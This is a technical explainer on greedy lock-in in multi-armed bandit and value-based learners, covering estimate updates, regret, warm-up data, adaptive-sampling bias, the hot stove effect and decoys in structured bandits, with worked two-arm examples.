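# Greedy lock-in: how bandit and value-based learners give up on good actions, and how the failure compares with the five-and-ten problem

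## Bandits, action values and greedy choice

Greedy lock-in is a failure of trial-and-error learning in which a learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest gives up on a good one. A few unlucky results can make it rate the good action low and stop taking it, so it never collects the results that would have raised the rating. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, have known of the problem for decades. They usually study it in a very simple model, the multi-armed bandit. In the five-and-ten problem, a decision theory puzzle with a similar outline, an agent takes five dollars when it could have had ten, because of a false or vacuous belief about what taking the ten would bring.

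### The bandit setting

The name comes from "one-armed bandit," slang for a slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a gambler facing several machines that look identical but pay differently. The gambler wants to win as much money as possible over the evening but does not know which machine is best.

Formally, a learner has a fixed set of actions, called arms, and plays for T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn independently from that arm's distribution. The distributions stay the same from round toround, and the learner does not know them at the start. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the simplest case every reward is either 0 or 1, so the probability of a 1 completely describes an arm.

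Medical trials were the original application of bandit problems. Each treatment is an arm, each patient is a round, and the doctor wants to find the best treatment without giving too many patients a worse one. Slivkins's other examples include a news site that chooses a headline for each visitor and counts clicks.

Two arms are enough to show how lock-in works. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, while arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, or even that A is better. The arms are easy to tell apart with enough data. After a hundred pulls of each, A would have the higher average in more than 99 runs out of 100. A learner that settles on B for good has therefore failed to gather enough data, rather than reached a limit on what data can reveal.

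### Action values and how a learner estimates them

An arm's action value is the average reward it would bring if taken, which is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. An arm's gap is how far its value falls below the best arm's, so B has a gap of 0.2. The learner doesn't know these values, so it keeps an estimate of each.

The obvious estimate of an arm's action value is the sample average, which is the total reward received from the arm divided by the number of times the learner has pulled it. As the number of pulls grows, the sample average converges to the true action value.

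A learner does not need to store all its past rewards to compute this. Suppose it has just made its n-th pull of an arm. The earlier n − 1 rewards add up to (n − 1) × old estimate, so the new average is ((n − 1) × old estimate + reward) / n. Rearranging gives

new estimate = old estimate + (1/n) × (reward − old estimate).

The bracket is the error of the old estimate. The learner corrects a fraction 1/n of it, so early results move a sample average much more than late ones. If A has given rewards of 1, 1 and 0, its estimate is about 0.67. A reward of 0 on the fourth pull gives an error of −0.67, and correcting a quarter of that lowers the estimate to 0.5. The same reward on the hundredth pull, with the estimate at 0.7, would lower it by only 0.007.

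Many learning methods keep this form and change only the fraction, known as the step size:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate).

With a step size of 1/n, the rule yields the sample average. The common alternative is a constant step size, such as 0.1, with which the learner corrects a tenth of the error at every pull, however many came before. Recent rewards then count for more than old ones: the latest has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081. The initial estimate also keeps some weight, about 35% after ten pulls and about half a percent after fifty. A constant step size suits arms whose payoffs drift over time, because old evidence fades. However, the estimate never settles, and for arm A it would keep fluctuating around 0.7, typically by about 0.1.

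Under either step size, the learner updates its estimate for an arm only when it pulls that arm, so a thousand pulls of B leave the estimate for A unchanged. The n in the formula counts pulls of one arm, not rounds of play.

The same terms apply to problems where the situation changes, such as a board game or a robot finding its way through a building. For each state s (the situation it is in) and action a, the learner keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of all the reward that follows, including reward in later states. A bandit is the case with a single state, and the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* notes that much of the theory about when to try new actions deals with that case. Q-learning, the best-known method for filling in a table of these estimates, uses the update above but replaces the reward with a different quantity.

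### Greedy choice, warm-up data and exploration

A learner also needs a rule for choosing an arm based on its estimates. The greedy rule is to take the arm with the highest current estimate, breaking ties arbitrarily. A greedy learner follows this rule in every round.

The greedy rule is a sensible one to try. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a graduate-level monograph, presents it as the natural extension of ordinary statistical learning, where choosing whatever fits the data best comes with good guarantees. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, add practical reasons: exploration gives the present user an apparently worse option for the benefit of later users, it complicates the engineering, and a platform often cannot make its users do it. Shoppers who read reviews are the standard example. Each buys the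 product that looks best from the reviews so far, and nobody tries a doubtful one to inform future customers. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, model such a crowd as a bandit learner in which each customer makes one decision. When the customers go by plain averages, the crowd as a whole is a greedy learner, although no one designed it to be one.

Exploitation means pulling the arm that currently looks best, and exploration means pulling any other arm, whether at random or to learn about it. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, describe a dilemma between the two, because a single pull usually cannot do both. Pulling an arm that looks worse gives up some expected reward now in exchange for information that may or may not increase reward later, and a greedy learner never makes that trade on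 purpose.

Before its first pull, a greedy learner has no averages to compare. If it fills the gap with a default number (the monograph uses zero), it acts without evidence. The usual solution is warm-up data, a set of samples the learner receives before it starts choosing. Slivkins and colleagues define warm-up data as coming from initial rounds in which something other than the greedy rule picks the arms. The greedy rule picks them in all later rounds, so warm-up data is the only exploration built into a greedy learner's design.

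In the two-armed example, the learner pulls each arm once as a warm-up, then chooses greedily from then on. Each reward is 0 or 1. This setup follows the classic illustration in the field, which Slivkins and colleagues repeat and *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) also includes. The warm-up has four possible outcomes.

| A's first reward | B's first reward | Chance | Greedy learner's next choice |
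|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | tie |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | tie |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | B |

The classic illustration is meant to show the case in the last row, where a greedy learner can get stuck on the worse arm. This case can arise by ordinary chance, when a good arm gives no reward on one pull, which happens three times in ten, and a mediocre arm happens to give one.

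### Regret, and what counts as failure

A raw total of rewards is a poor measure of a learner, because some problems are simply more generous than others. Bandit theory compares the learner with someone who knew the best arm from the start and always took it. The shortfall is the regret:

regret after T rounds = T × (value of the best arm) − (sum of the values of the arms the learner took).

The formula uses the arms' true values, not the rewards the learner happens to draw. In the example, each pull of A adds no regret and each pull of B adds 0.2, even if it gives a reward of 1, so the regret is 0.2 times the number of times the learner has taken B. Regret still varies from run to run, because luck affects which arms the learner takes. Theorists therefore mostly work with expected regret, the average over all possible runs.

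Bandit researchers look at how regret grows with T. A learner that takes B in every round loses 0.2 per round, so its regret is 0.2 × T. Regret proportional to time (linear regret) counts as failure because, in the long run, the learner does no better than one that never learned anything. Success requires at least sublinear regret, meaning that regret divided by T shrinks towards zero, so the learner's average reward approaches that of the best arm. Slivkins and colleagues call the distinction between linear and sublinear regret the standard "first-order" test of success and failure in bandits.

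Good learners do far better than the minimum. On a fixed problem their regret grows like the logarithm of T. The bounds that Slivkins derives for such methods have the form of a constant times log T divided by the gap, for each inferior arm. If one sets the constant to 1, purely for illustration, the bound for the two-armed example is 5 × ln T, and the comparison looks like this:

| Rounds | Regret if always on B | Regret at 5 × ln T | Loss per round at 5 × ln T |
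|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | about 35 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | about 46 | 0.0046 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | about 69 | 0.00007 |

Going from ten thousand rounds to a million adds 198,000 to the regret in one column and 23 in the other.

According to *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Lai and Robbins were the first to show that regret in this problem must grow at least logarithmically. The paper itself showed that simple and efficient methods achieve that rate at every point in time, not only in the limit. The lower limit applies to learners that do well whichever arm is best. A program that always takes A has no regret in this example, but its regret would be linear if the two arms traded places. Roughly, a learner that wants to stay right about B must go back to it now and then, at longer and longer intervals, and those visits make its regret grow logarithmically.

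A second kind of guarantee covers the worst possible problem for a fixed number of rounds, T. The gap between the arms may then be so small that telling them apart takes most of the rounds. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, the best achievable regret in this case grows like the square root of T, which is much faster than logarithmically but still sublinear.

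Because expected regret is an average over runs, it can be linear even when most runs go well. If a learner has a chance p of settling on B permanently right after the warm-up, its expected regret is at least p × 0.2 for every later round. With p at one in a hundred, that comes to about 2,000 after a million rounds and keeps growing at the same rate. So a theorem that greedy choice "fails" on some problem, in the sense of linear expected regret, may apply to a learner that finds the best arm in 99 runs out of 100 and never recovers in the other one. The size of p matters a good deal in practice, but expected regret is linear for any fixed p above zero.

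### Estimates for actions the learner does not take

How much a learner finds out after each round depends on the problem, as Slivkins's examples show. Someone who invests a dollar in one stock each morning can see in the evening how every other stock did as well. A shop that sells a song at some price learns that the customer would also have bought it at any lower price. A news site that shows a visitor one headline learns nothing about the headlines it did not show. In the standard bandit, as on the news site, the learner sees only the reward of the arm it took.

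Suppose the learner takes B in round 3 and receives 1. Bandit theorists call the reward it would have received from A in that round the counterfactual reward. With bandit feedback, the learner never sees this reward. With full feedback, as in the stock example, it would see the rewards of both arms and could update both estimates in every round.

The learner still has an estimate for A. While it is taking B, that estimate is a prediction of the average reward it would receive if it took A instead. In the last row of the warm-up table, the prediction is 0, based on a single pull, but the true average is 0.7. The greedy rule uses this prediction in every round, since choosing B means judging that A would bring less. Each pull of B produces a new reward to compare with B's estimate, but a low estimate for A keeps the learner from pulling A and getting the rewards that would test it.

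## Why a low estimate can last forever and a high one cannot

A greedy learner can rate an action too low or too high. When an overestimate leads it to choose an action, the rewards it then receives correct the estimate. Suppose it rates A correctly at 0.7 but rates B at 0.9, when B's true value is 0.5. It picks B. Each pull brings 0.5 on average, so B's estimate falls. After enough pulls, the estimate drops below 0.7 and the learner switches to A, having lost some reward in the meantime.

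Now suppose the learner rates B correctly at 0.5 and A at 0.3. It picks B again, and B's rewards average about 0.5. Unless B's average happens to fall to 0.3, the learner keeps picking B and doesn't update its estimate of A.

When a greedy learner has two arms, the lower of the two estimates can never rise. The learner pulls only the arm with the higher estimate, so only that estimate changes. The lower of the two therefore stays the same unless the changed estimate drops below it, and then the minimum falls.

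An overestimate can also last, but only if it is still too low for the learner to choose that action. The learner might stop pulling B when its estimate is 0.6 and stay with A, whose average is near 0.7. B's estimate would then stay too high forever, but the learner would lose no reward because A is better.

Not every underestimate of A is dangerous either. As the learner keeps pulling B, B's sample average converges to 0.5. If A's estimate is 0.6, B's average will eventually fall below it and the learner will go back to A. To abandon A permanently, the learner must estimate it below B's true value of 0.5, which in this example means an estimate more than 0.2 too low.

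### The calculation for arms A and B

A single warm-up pull of each arm can easily produce an error that large. In the last row of the warm-up table, which has probability 0.15, A's estimate is 0 and B's is 1. B's average after n pulls is at least 1/n, however badly it does from here, because the first reward stays in the total. B's average therefore always stays above A's estimate of 0, and the learner never tries A again.

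This outcome alone adds 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 per round to the expected regret, or 30,000 over a million rounds.

If both warm-up pulls return 0, which also has probability 0.15, the arms stay tied at 0 until one of them returns 1. That arm's average is positive from then on, so the learner never pulls the other again, and the other's estimate stays at 0. If ties always go to the same arm, the learner settles on that arm. If a fair coin breaks ties, the chance in each round that the learner pulls A and gets a 1 is 0.35, and for B it is 0.25, so B is the first to return 1 with probability 0.25/0.60 = 5/12. That adds 0.0625 to the probability of settling on B, for a total of 0.2125 and an expected loss of at least 0.0425 per round.

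The learner can also give up on A after a good start. Suppose both warm-up pulls return 1, ties go to A, and A's next pull returns 0. A's average is now 0.5, so the learner pulls B until B's average also falls to 0.5. It then tries A again and gets another 0, which lowers A's average to 1/3. B's average may now stay above 1/3 forever. We can find the chance of this by comparing B's total reward with a line that rises by 1/3 per pull. A reward of 1 moves the total two steps up relative to the line, and a 0 moves it one step down. The chance q of ever falling by one step satisfies q = 1/2 + q³/2, which gives q ≈ 0.618. B starts at least one step above the line, so it stays above with probability at least 0.38. This sequence alone accounts for at least 1.2% of all runs.

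More warm-up data makes the first route to failure very unlikely. With ten pulls of each arm, the chance that A returns only zeros is about six in a million. Banihashem and colleagues note that this chance shrinks exponentially with the number of initial samples. They also prove much larger failure probabilities by other routes, which the next section covers.

### What counts as lock-in

A greedy learner is locked in from round t if it takes the same arm in every round from t onwards while another arm has a higher action value. The arm it keeps taking is the incumbent.

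The definition of lock-in covers all future choices, so a record of past choices usually can't establish it. At one point in the last example, A averages 0.5 after a 1 and a 0, and B averages 1 after one pull. B's average is certain to reach 0.5 eventually, because the running total of fair coin flips always returns to an even split. Half the time, the learner is back on A after one more pull of B. But in about 2.5% of cases the wait is longer than 1,000 pulls, and the average wait is infinite. Someone looking at such a run after 1,000 rounds could easily mistake very slow learning for lock-in.

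A permanently false estimate doesn't count as lock-in if it only makes the learner drop the worse arm. If A returns 1 and B returns 0 in the warm-up, the learner never tries B again and rates it at 0 forever. That estimate is badly wrong, and a false estimate of A would form in the same way, but the learner loses nothing because A is the better arm. This happens in 35% of runs, more often than the harmful case in which A returns 0 and B returns 1.

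Bandit theorists also use the term "incomplete learning." Banihashem and colleagues define it as a positive probability that the learner chooses the best action only finitely often, even if it plays forever. Incomplete learning is a property of a learner on a given problem, while lock-in is a state that a particular run can enter. With two arms of unequal value, a greedy learner shows incomplete learning exactly when lock-in has a positive probability. With more arms, incomplete learning can occur without lock-in, because a learner might abandon the best arm and alternate forever between two equally good inferior ones, which leaves no single incumbent. Learners that aren't greedy can also show incomplete learning, including those that give up on an arm after weighing what another try would be worth.

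With a constant step size, the learner can lock in to B only if A's estimate is exactly zero. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and an unlucky warm-up has left A's estimate at 0.1. B's estimate keeps fluctuating however long the learner pulls B, and a long enough run of zero rewards will bring it below any positive number. Such a run is certain eventually, so the learner will go back to A.

The switch away from B may take a very long time. Starting from 0.5, sixteen zeros in a row bring B's estimate down to 0.093, and any sixteen pulls of B have a 1 in 65,536 chance of all returning zero. Longer sequences with an occasional 1 can also bring the estimate that low, so a rough estimate of the wait is tens of thousands of pulls. The definition counts this as slow learning, but over 10,000 rounds it would usually lose as much reward as lock-in. The waits also tend to get longer, because the lower of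 the two estimates never rises and drops further with each switch.

If A's estimate is exactly 0 and B's is positive, the learner never returns to A. Each reward of zero from B multiplies B's estimate by 0.9, which leaves it positive and so still above A's. The 15% case from the warm-up is therefore lock-in under either step size.

Escaping a low positive estimate also depends on B's rewards being noisy. If B gave a reward of exactly 0.5 every time, its estimate would settle at 0.5, and any lower estimate of A would then last forever, even with a constant step size.

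### The bias in the averages

Because of this asymmetry, the learner's estimate of A is too low on average across many runs, even though every reward is a fair draw from A's distribution.

A's expected long-run estimate is at least 0.105 below its true value of 0.7. In at least 15% of runs, the estimate stays at 0. In the rest, the learner either keeps pulling A, so the estimate converges to 0.7, or abandons A with the estimate below 0.7. The expected estimate is therefore at most 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595.

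*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives formulas for the bias after three rounds: one pull of each arm, then one greedy choice, with ties going to the first arm. For A and B, the biases are −0.0525 and −0.0375. A's bias comes entirely from the 15% of runs in which A returns 0 and B returns 1. In those runs the learner skips a second pull of A, which would have raised A's average from 0 to 0.35 in expectation, so the missing correction is 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.0525.

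Nie and colleagues also proved that, at any round fixed in advance, the expected sample average of every arm is at or below its true value if the method meets two conditions. First, raising an arm's average never makes the method less likely to choose it, other things being equal. Second, when the method doesn't choose an arm, that arm's past results don't affect which of the others it chooses. With two arms, the first condition is enough. An arm's expected average equals its true value only if the number of pulls doesn't depend on the arm's own results.

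The bias can arise even if the learner samples an option less after bad results rather than avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner that samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the first two payoffs average +1, the expected final average after ten more is 1/6. If they average −1, the expected final average after one more is −2/3. Across all cases, the final average has an expected value of −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

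Denrell proves similar results for learners with a constant step size. Bayesian learners, who account for sample size, are correct on average across all the options they might face. But more than half of them still end with estimates below the prior average when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed and better first impressions lead to larger samples.

The sign of the bias depends on how an analyst uses the data. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the earlier result misleading for practitioners because it covers only an arm and a time chosen in advance. They show that the bias equals the negative of the covariance between an arm's average and its number of pulls, divided by its expected number of pulls. If good results lead to more pulls, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative.

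Stopping an experiment when the results look good biases the averages upward. If someone pulls B until it first pays 1 and then stops, B's expected average is about 0.69, above its true mean of 0.5. Reporting only the arm with the highest average also biases the reported average upward. The averages in a finished experiment can therefore be too high overall, even if the learner's choices pushed each of them down.

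Shin and colleagues show that several standard methods that do explore also push averages down, so a negative bias alone isn't evidence of lock-in. A lasting bias in the best arm's average does seem specific to greedy choice. In simulations with three arms over 500 rounds, Nie and colleagues found that this bias soon disappeared under a method based on upper confidence bounds, but levelled off below zero under greedy choice. They attribute the difference to runs in which the greedy learner gets stuck on a worse arm.

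### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and organisation theorists call this mechanism the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) uses it to explain why people and organisations can look averse to risk and change, without assuming that they dislike risk. A learner that repeats whatever has worked will be biased against options that look worse at first than they are, and this affects risky and new options most.

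The learner in this example can give up on A for good only because A's reward is sometimes 0. If the reward were always 0.7, one pull would give the right estimate, and B's average would sooner or later fall below it. Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias against risky options, but the learner then spends more time on options that really are poor.

Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, give a condition for when the bias makes a learner favour the worse of two options. The safe option always pays 1, and the risky one pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner updates its estimates with a constant step size α and picks each option with a probability that rises with its estimate. A parameter β sets how closely choices follow the estimates.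 In the long run, the learner chooses the safe option more than half the time if α(β + 1) is greater than 2. This requires a β above 19 when the step size is 0.1, but only above 3 when it is 0.5. Greedy choice is the limit of infinite β, so it exceeds the threshold at any step size.

Rich and Gureckis (2015) tested a related effect in people in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*. In their experiment, 101 participants, recruited online, played a beekeeper choosing whether to harvest hives. There were sixteen kinds of bee, which differed in four features, such as striped or spotted bodies. Bees with one combination of two of these features were dangerous, and they occupied a quarter of the hives. Harvesting a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting a dangerous one cost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. One group learned what a hive held only if they harvested it,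 while the other also learned what was in the hives they avoided.

After 64 visits, both groups took a test without feedback.

| | Feedback only after harvesting | Feedback every time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the test | 71.5% | 81.5% |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives (true share 25%) | 35.8% | 28.2% |
| Participants who identified the two relevant features | 22.9% | 40.4% |

The difference in correct choices was statistically significant, and the other two differences fell just short of the usual threshold. By the end of the learning phase, both groups avoided dangerous hives equally well. But the group with limited feedback was less willing to harvest friendly ones, as the asymmetry predicts.

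The experiment isn't a clean case of lock-in, though, because each kind of bee was always friendly or always dangerous, so nobody was misled by an unlucky draw from a good hive. Many participants seem to have noticed only one of the two relevant features and avoided every hive that had it, including safe ones. In a computer simulation of the task, Rich and Gureckis gave a learner the same amount of feedback but spread it randomly over all the hives, and the bias disappeared. The bias in the simulation therefore came from which hives the learner got feedback on, rather than how little feedback it got.

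Evidence for the simpler version, with one uncertain option, is more disputed. Denrell describes the experimental support as good, while Rich and Gureckis say that the effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. One likely reason is that people aren't greedy learners. In the beehive experiment, participants who got feedback only when they harvested did so more at the start than the other group, apparently to gain information.

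Teodorescu and Erev (2013), in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, also found that people keep exploring, though often too little. They let 20 students choose among 144 keys, where pressing a new key usually lost a little money but occasionally won a lot, so that trying new keys paid on average. In the last 20 of 100 trials, the students still tried a new key 31% of the time. When new keys usually won a little but occasionally lost a lot, so that exploring was a mistake, the rate was 69%. Teodorescu and Erev attribute this to people relying on small samples, in which rare results seldom appear. People can therefore explore too little for reasons other than the hot stove effect, but even then few stop completely the way a greedy learner does.

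## When greedy learners get stuck and when they do not

With more warm-up data, arm A soon becomes very unlikely to return only zeros, which by itself would suggest that a modest amount makes greedy choice safe. When Banihashem and colleagues studied the question in 2023, they knew of no general result, published or folklore, showing otherwise. Earlier theorems covered special problems, such as setting prices when demand is linear, and showed only that greedy choice could fail with positive probability after one or two initial samples.

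### Warm-up data and the gap between the arms

A learner can abandon A even if A's warm-up rewards are not all zeros. This happens whenever A's average ends the warm-up at or below some level and B's average then stays above that level forever. Suppose the level is 0.4 and the learner pulls each arm ten times in the warm-up. The chance that A gives a reward in at most four of its ten pulls is 4.7%. The chance that B's average stays above 0.4 from its tenth pull onwards is about 48%, by the same kind of random-walk calculation as for the line at 1/3. The two events are independent because they depend on separate rewards, so the learner locks in to B in at least 2.2% of runs. Lock-in after A returns all zeros happens in about six runs in a million.

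Banihashem and colleagues turn this into a general proof. They pick two levels slightly below B's true value and require A's warm-up average to be under the lower one and B's average never to drop under the upper one. The first event has a probability of at least about e^(−constant × N × d²), where d is the distance from A's true value down to the lower level. The probability of the second is at least proportional to the distance between the upper level and B's true value, however long the learner plays. With both levels about 1/√N below B's value, the chance that the learner never pulls A after the warm-up is at least of the order of

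(1/√N) × e^(−constant × N × gap²).

The proof requires a few warm-up pulls of each arm and true values that are not too close to 0 or 1.

The exponential factor matters only once N × gap² is well above 1. For A and B the gap is 0.2, so N × gap² reaches 1 at 25 pulls of each arm. If A's reward probability were 0.52 instead of 0.7, that would take 2,500 pulls of each. Until then the bound falls only as 1/√N, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller. Warm-up data therefore gives strong protection only when there is almost enough to identify the better arm on its own.

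For small gaps, the bound probably understates the chance of getting stuck. Quadrupling the warm-up halves the typical error in both averages. If the gap is also halved, the errors stay the same size relative to the gap, so the chance of getting stuck should stay roughly constant. Getting stuck does less harm, though, because each round on the worse arm loses half as much reward.

Pessimism can strengthen lock-in because it lowers the rating of the least-pulled arm most, and further pulls of the favoured arm widen the difference. A pessimistic learner rates each arm at its average minus a margin for uncertainty, √(η/n), where n is the number of pulls of that arm and η sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose η is 0.1 and, after ten pulls each, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.5. Both margins are 0.1, so the ratings are 0.3 and 0.4. After a thousand pulls of B, its margin is 0.01, and if its average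 is still 0.5, its rating is 0.49. A's rating is still 0.3 because the learner has stopped pulling it.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that pessimistic learners have the same lower bound on the chance of failure as plain greedy ones. The bound does not depend on η, provided the number of warm-up pulls is large compared with η, and it holds even if the degree of pessimism changes from round to round. For optimistic learners, which add the margin, the chance of failure falls exponentially as η grows, with matching upper and lower bounds.

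Their simulations agree with this ordering. They ran each type of learner 1,000 times, for 1,000 rounds each, on two arms with values of 0.55 and 0.45, and again on arms with values of 0.51 and 0.49. They counted a run as failed from a given round if the learner took only the worse arm from then on. Failures were common, least so for optimistic learners and most so for pessimistic ones, with greedy learners in between. These counts include learners that would have returned to the better arm after a very long wait, as well as those that were locked in permanently.

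### Decoys

In many problems, unlike those discussed so far, the learner can infer something about one arm from another. For example, a shop that sells few units at one price learns something about slightly higher prices. Slivkins and colleagues study greedy choice in such problems, which they call structured bandits. The learner starts with a set of models, one of which is true, and each model assigns a value to every arm. In every round, the learner finds the model with the smallest total squared error on its data so far and takes that model's best arm.

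Whether this works depends on whether the set contains a decoy. A decoy is a false model that meets two conditions:

- its best arm is inferior in reality;
- it gives that arm its true value.

If the true values are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, the model "A = 0.3, B = 0.5" is a decoy. A greedy learner with this model chooses B and receives 0.5 on average, as the model predicts. More pulls of B confirm that prediction but do not test the model's incorrect value for A.

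The model "A = 0.6, B = 0.5" is also wrong about A, but it isn't a decoy, because a learner that believes it takes A and learns A's true value. The same holds for any overestimate of A. The definition thus captures the asymmetry between low and high estimates without referring to averages or step sizes.

Slivkins and colleagues call the opposite condition self-identifiability. An inferior arm is self-identifiable if knowing its exact value and the set of possible models is enough to prove that it is inferior. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior arms are, which is true exactly when the set contains no decoy.

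Suppose the learner knows that the two values add up to 1.2. It can then rule out the decoy "A = 0.3, B = 0.5", which adds up to 0.8. If B's value is 0.5, A's must be 0.7. After the unlucky warm-up in which A returns 0 and B returns 1, the learner picks B, as before. But if B has returned 1 in five of its first ten pulls, counting the warm-up, the best fit to all eleven results is about 0.64 for A and 0.56 for B, and the learner switches to A. Pulling B has corrected the estimate of A, which could never happen when the arms were unrelated.

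A greedy learner can get stuck even when it has only a few possibilities to consider. For example, it might know that B's value is 0.5 and that A's is either 0.7 or 0.3. Once A's average falls below 0.5, the learner will consider 0.3 more likely and take B forever, because B's results give no information about A. If ties go to the higher value, this happens as soon as A's failures outnumber its successes. When A's value is actually 0.7, the chance of that ever happening is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

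### The theorem and its proof

For any finite set of models, Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy choice has sublinear regret for every amount of warm-up data if and only if there is no decoy. Without a decoy, regret after t rounds is at most

warm-up rounds + (K/Γ)² × constant × log t,

where K is the number of arms and Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between the true value of any arm and the value another model gives it. With a decoy and one warm-up sample per arm, the learner has a positive probability of taking the decoy's best arm in every later round, which makes expected regret linear.

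To prove the first half, suppose the learner has pulled an inferior arm many times. The arm's average is then within Γ/2 of its true value. Any model that gives the arm a different value is off by at least Γ/2 from the average, and this error counts more heavily with every pull. The true model's total squared error across all the averages stays at most about K log t. So after enough pulls, the best-fitting model must give this arm its true value. With no decoy in the set, every such model ranks some other arm higher, so the learner stops pulling the inferior one.

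The second half combines two unlucky events. In the warm-up, every arm except the decoy's best arm returns a reward close to the decoy's prediction. After that, the average reward of the decoy's best arm stays close to its true value, which is also the value the decoy predicts. The decoy then fits the data better than any other model in every round. The two events are independent because they involve different arms, and each has a positive probability.

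The resulting lower bound on the chance of getting stuck is e^(−constant × K/Γ²), with Γ now measured from the decoy. This bound can be extremely small. In the example where A is worth either 0.7 or 0.3, K is 2 and Γ is 0.4, so with the constant set to 1 for illustration, the bound is about four in a million, whereas the direct calculation gave 43%. The theorem therefore proves that failure is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

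The two calculations also assume different rewards. The theorem assumes rewards with normally distributed noise, though its positive half also holds for rewards of 0 or 1. Its negative half also holds for rewards spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, but when only two rewards are possible, the chance of failure needs a separate calculation like the one above.

The result leaves some cases undecided when there are infinitely many models. Greedy choice succeeds if knowing an inferior arm's value to within some margin ε is enough to prove it inferior. In the example with a known sum, any margin below 0.1 will do, because A is better whenever B is worth less than 0.6. Greedy choice fails if some decoy stays in the set after any small change to its values. The best-fitting model may then keep changing forever while the learner's choice stays the same.

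Slivkins and colleagues also extend the theorem to learners that observe more than their own reward. A decoy must then match everything the learner would observe while taking the decoy's best arm. With full feedback, as in the stock example, the learner also sees the rewards of the arm it doesn't take. A false model of A would therefore conflict with the data even while the learner took B, so it could not be a decoy.

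Greedy choice succeeds on problems without decoys, but this is only a weak point in its favor. Any learner achieves sublinear regret on these problems if it stops taking an arm once the data have established the arm's value and shown it to be inferior.

### Problems that have decoys

Slivkins and colleagues then look for decoys in several standard kinds of problem, restricted to finitely many arms and models. In three of these kinds, almost all instances have decoys, and the exceptions are mainly near the edges of the allowed range.

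In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of numbers and its value is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. Suppose a machine has two switches, each set to +1 or −1, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The best setting is (+1, +1), worth 0.8, while (+1, −1) is worth 0.4. The false weights 0.2 and −0.2 make (+1, −1) the best setting and predict its true value of 0.4, so they form a decoy. A learner that keeps choosing (+1, −1) never observes what happens when only the second switch changes, so it cannot separate the two weights. The general construction reverses the sign of the smallest weight, then rescales the weights so that they predict the true value of the new best setting.

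In a Lipschitz bandit, the learner knows only a limit on how fast value can change from one arm to another, so similar arms have similar values. Any inferior arm with a positive value can be the best arm in some decoy. In that decoy, the arm has its true value, and the values of other arms fall with distance from it as fast as the limit allows, down to zero. Knowing that similar arms have similar values therefore doesn't help much, because the learner still can't rule out that a better arm some distance away is worthless.

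In the third kind, the arms are numbers and their values follow a polynomial curve. The decoy is the true curve shifted sideways by one step and lowered until its peak touches the original. Suppose arm a is worth 0.8 − (a − 0.6)² and arms are 0.1 apart. The best arm is then 0.6, worth 0.8. Shifting the peak to 0.5 and lowering it to 0.79 gives a decoy, because arm 0.5 really is worth 0.79. A learner stuck there loses only 0.01 per round. Its regret is linear, so it counts as a failure, but for many purposes the loss hardly matters.

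### Varied contexts

Greedy learners can do well when the situation differs from round to round. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before it chooses, such as a patient's age or the features of today's headlines. Slivkins and colleagues cite Kannan and colleagues (2018) and Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021), who found that greedy choice does well when values are linear in this information and the information is varied enough.

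For example, suppose a news site describes each headline by its length and novelty, and the click rate is a weighted sum of the two, with the same weights for every headline. Both features vary from day to day, so whichever headline the site shows, it eventually sees combinations varied enough to reveal both weights. A false belief about novelty then produces wrong predictions about headlines the site already shows, so it cannot persist as a decoy. The visitors and the day's news provide the variation that the site would otherwise need deliberate exploration to get.

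Slivkins and colleagues prove that no decoy exists if each arm's features vary independently of the other arms' features and, over time, cover every direction in feature space. Adding a little random noise to a single fixed context is enough, although less noise means slower learning. If the noise has standard deviation σ, regret after T rounds is at most on the order of √T/σ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

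This protection fails if an arm depends on a weight that no other arm uses. Suppose one item on the news site is a video, and the weight on "video" affects only that item. If that weight starts too low, the site never shows the video, and clicks on text headlines can't correct the mistake. The site can therefore miss a good video just as it could if the arms were unrelated.

Varied contexts also don't help much unless the learner has a formula for applying what it learns in one part of the problem to another. If it knows only that similar contexts and arms have similar values, decoys again exist for almost all instances. According to Slivkins and colleagues, large-scale experiments with contextual methods, including those by Bietti and colleagues (2021), have confirmed that exploration is needed in some settings and found that greedy choice performs well in others.

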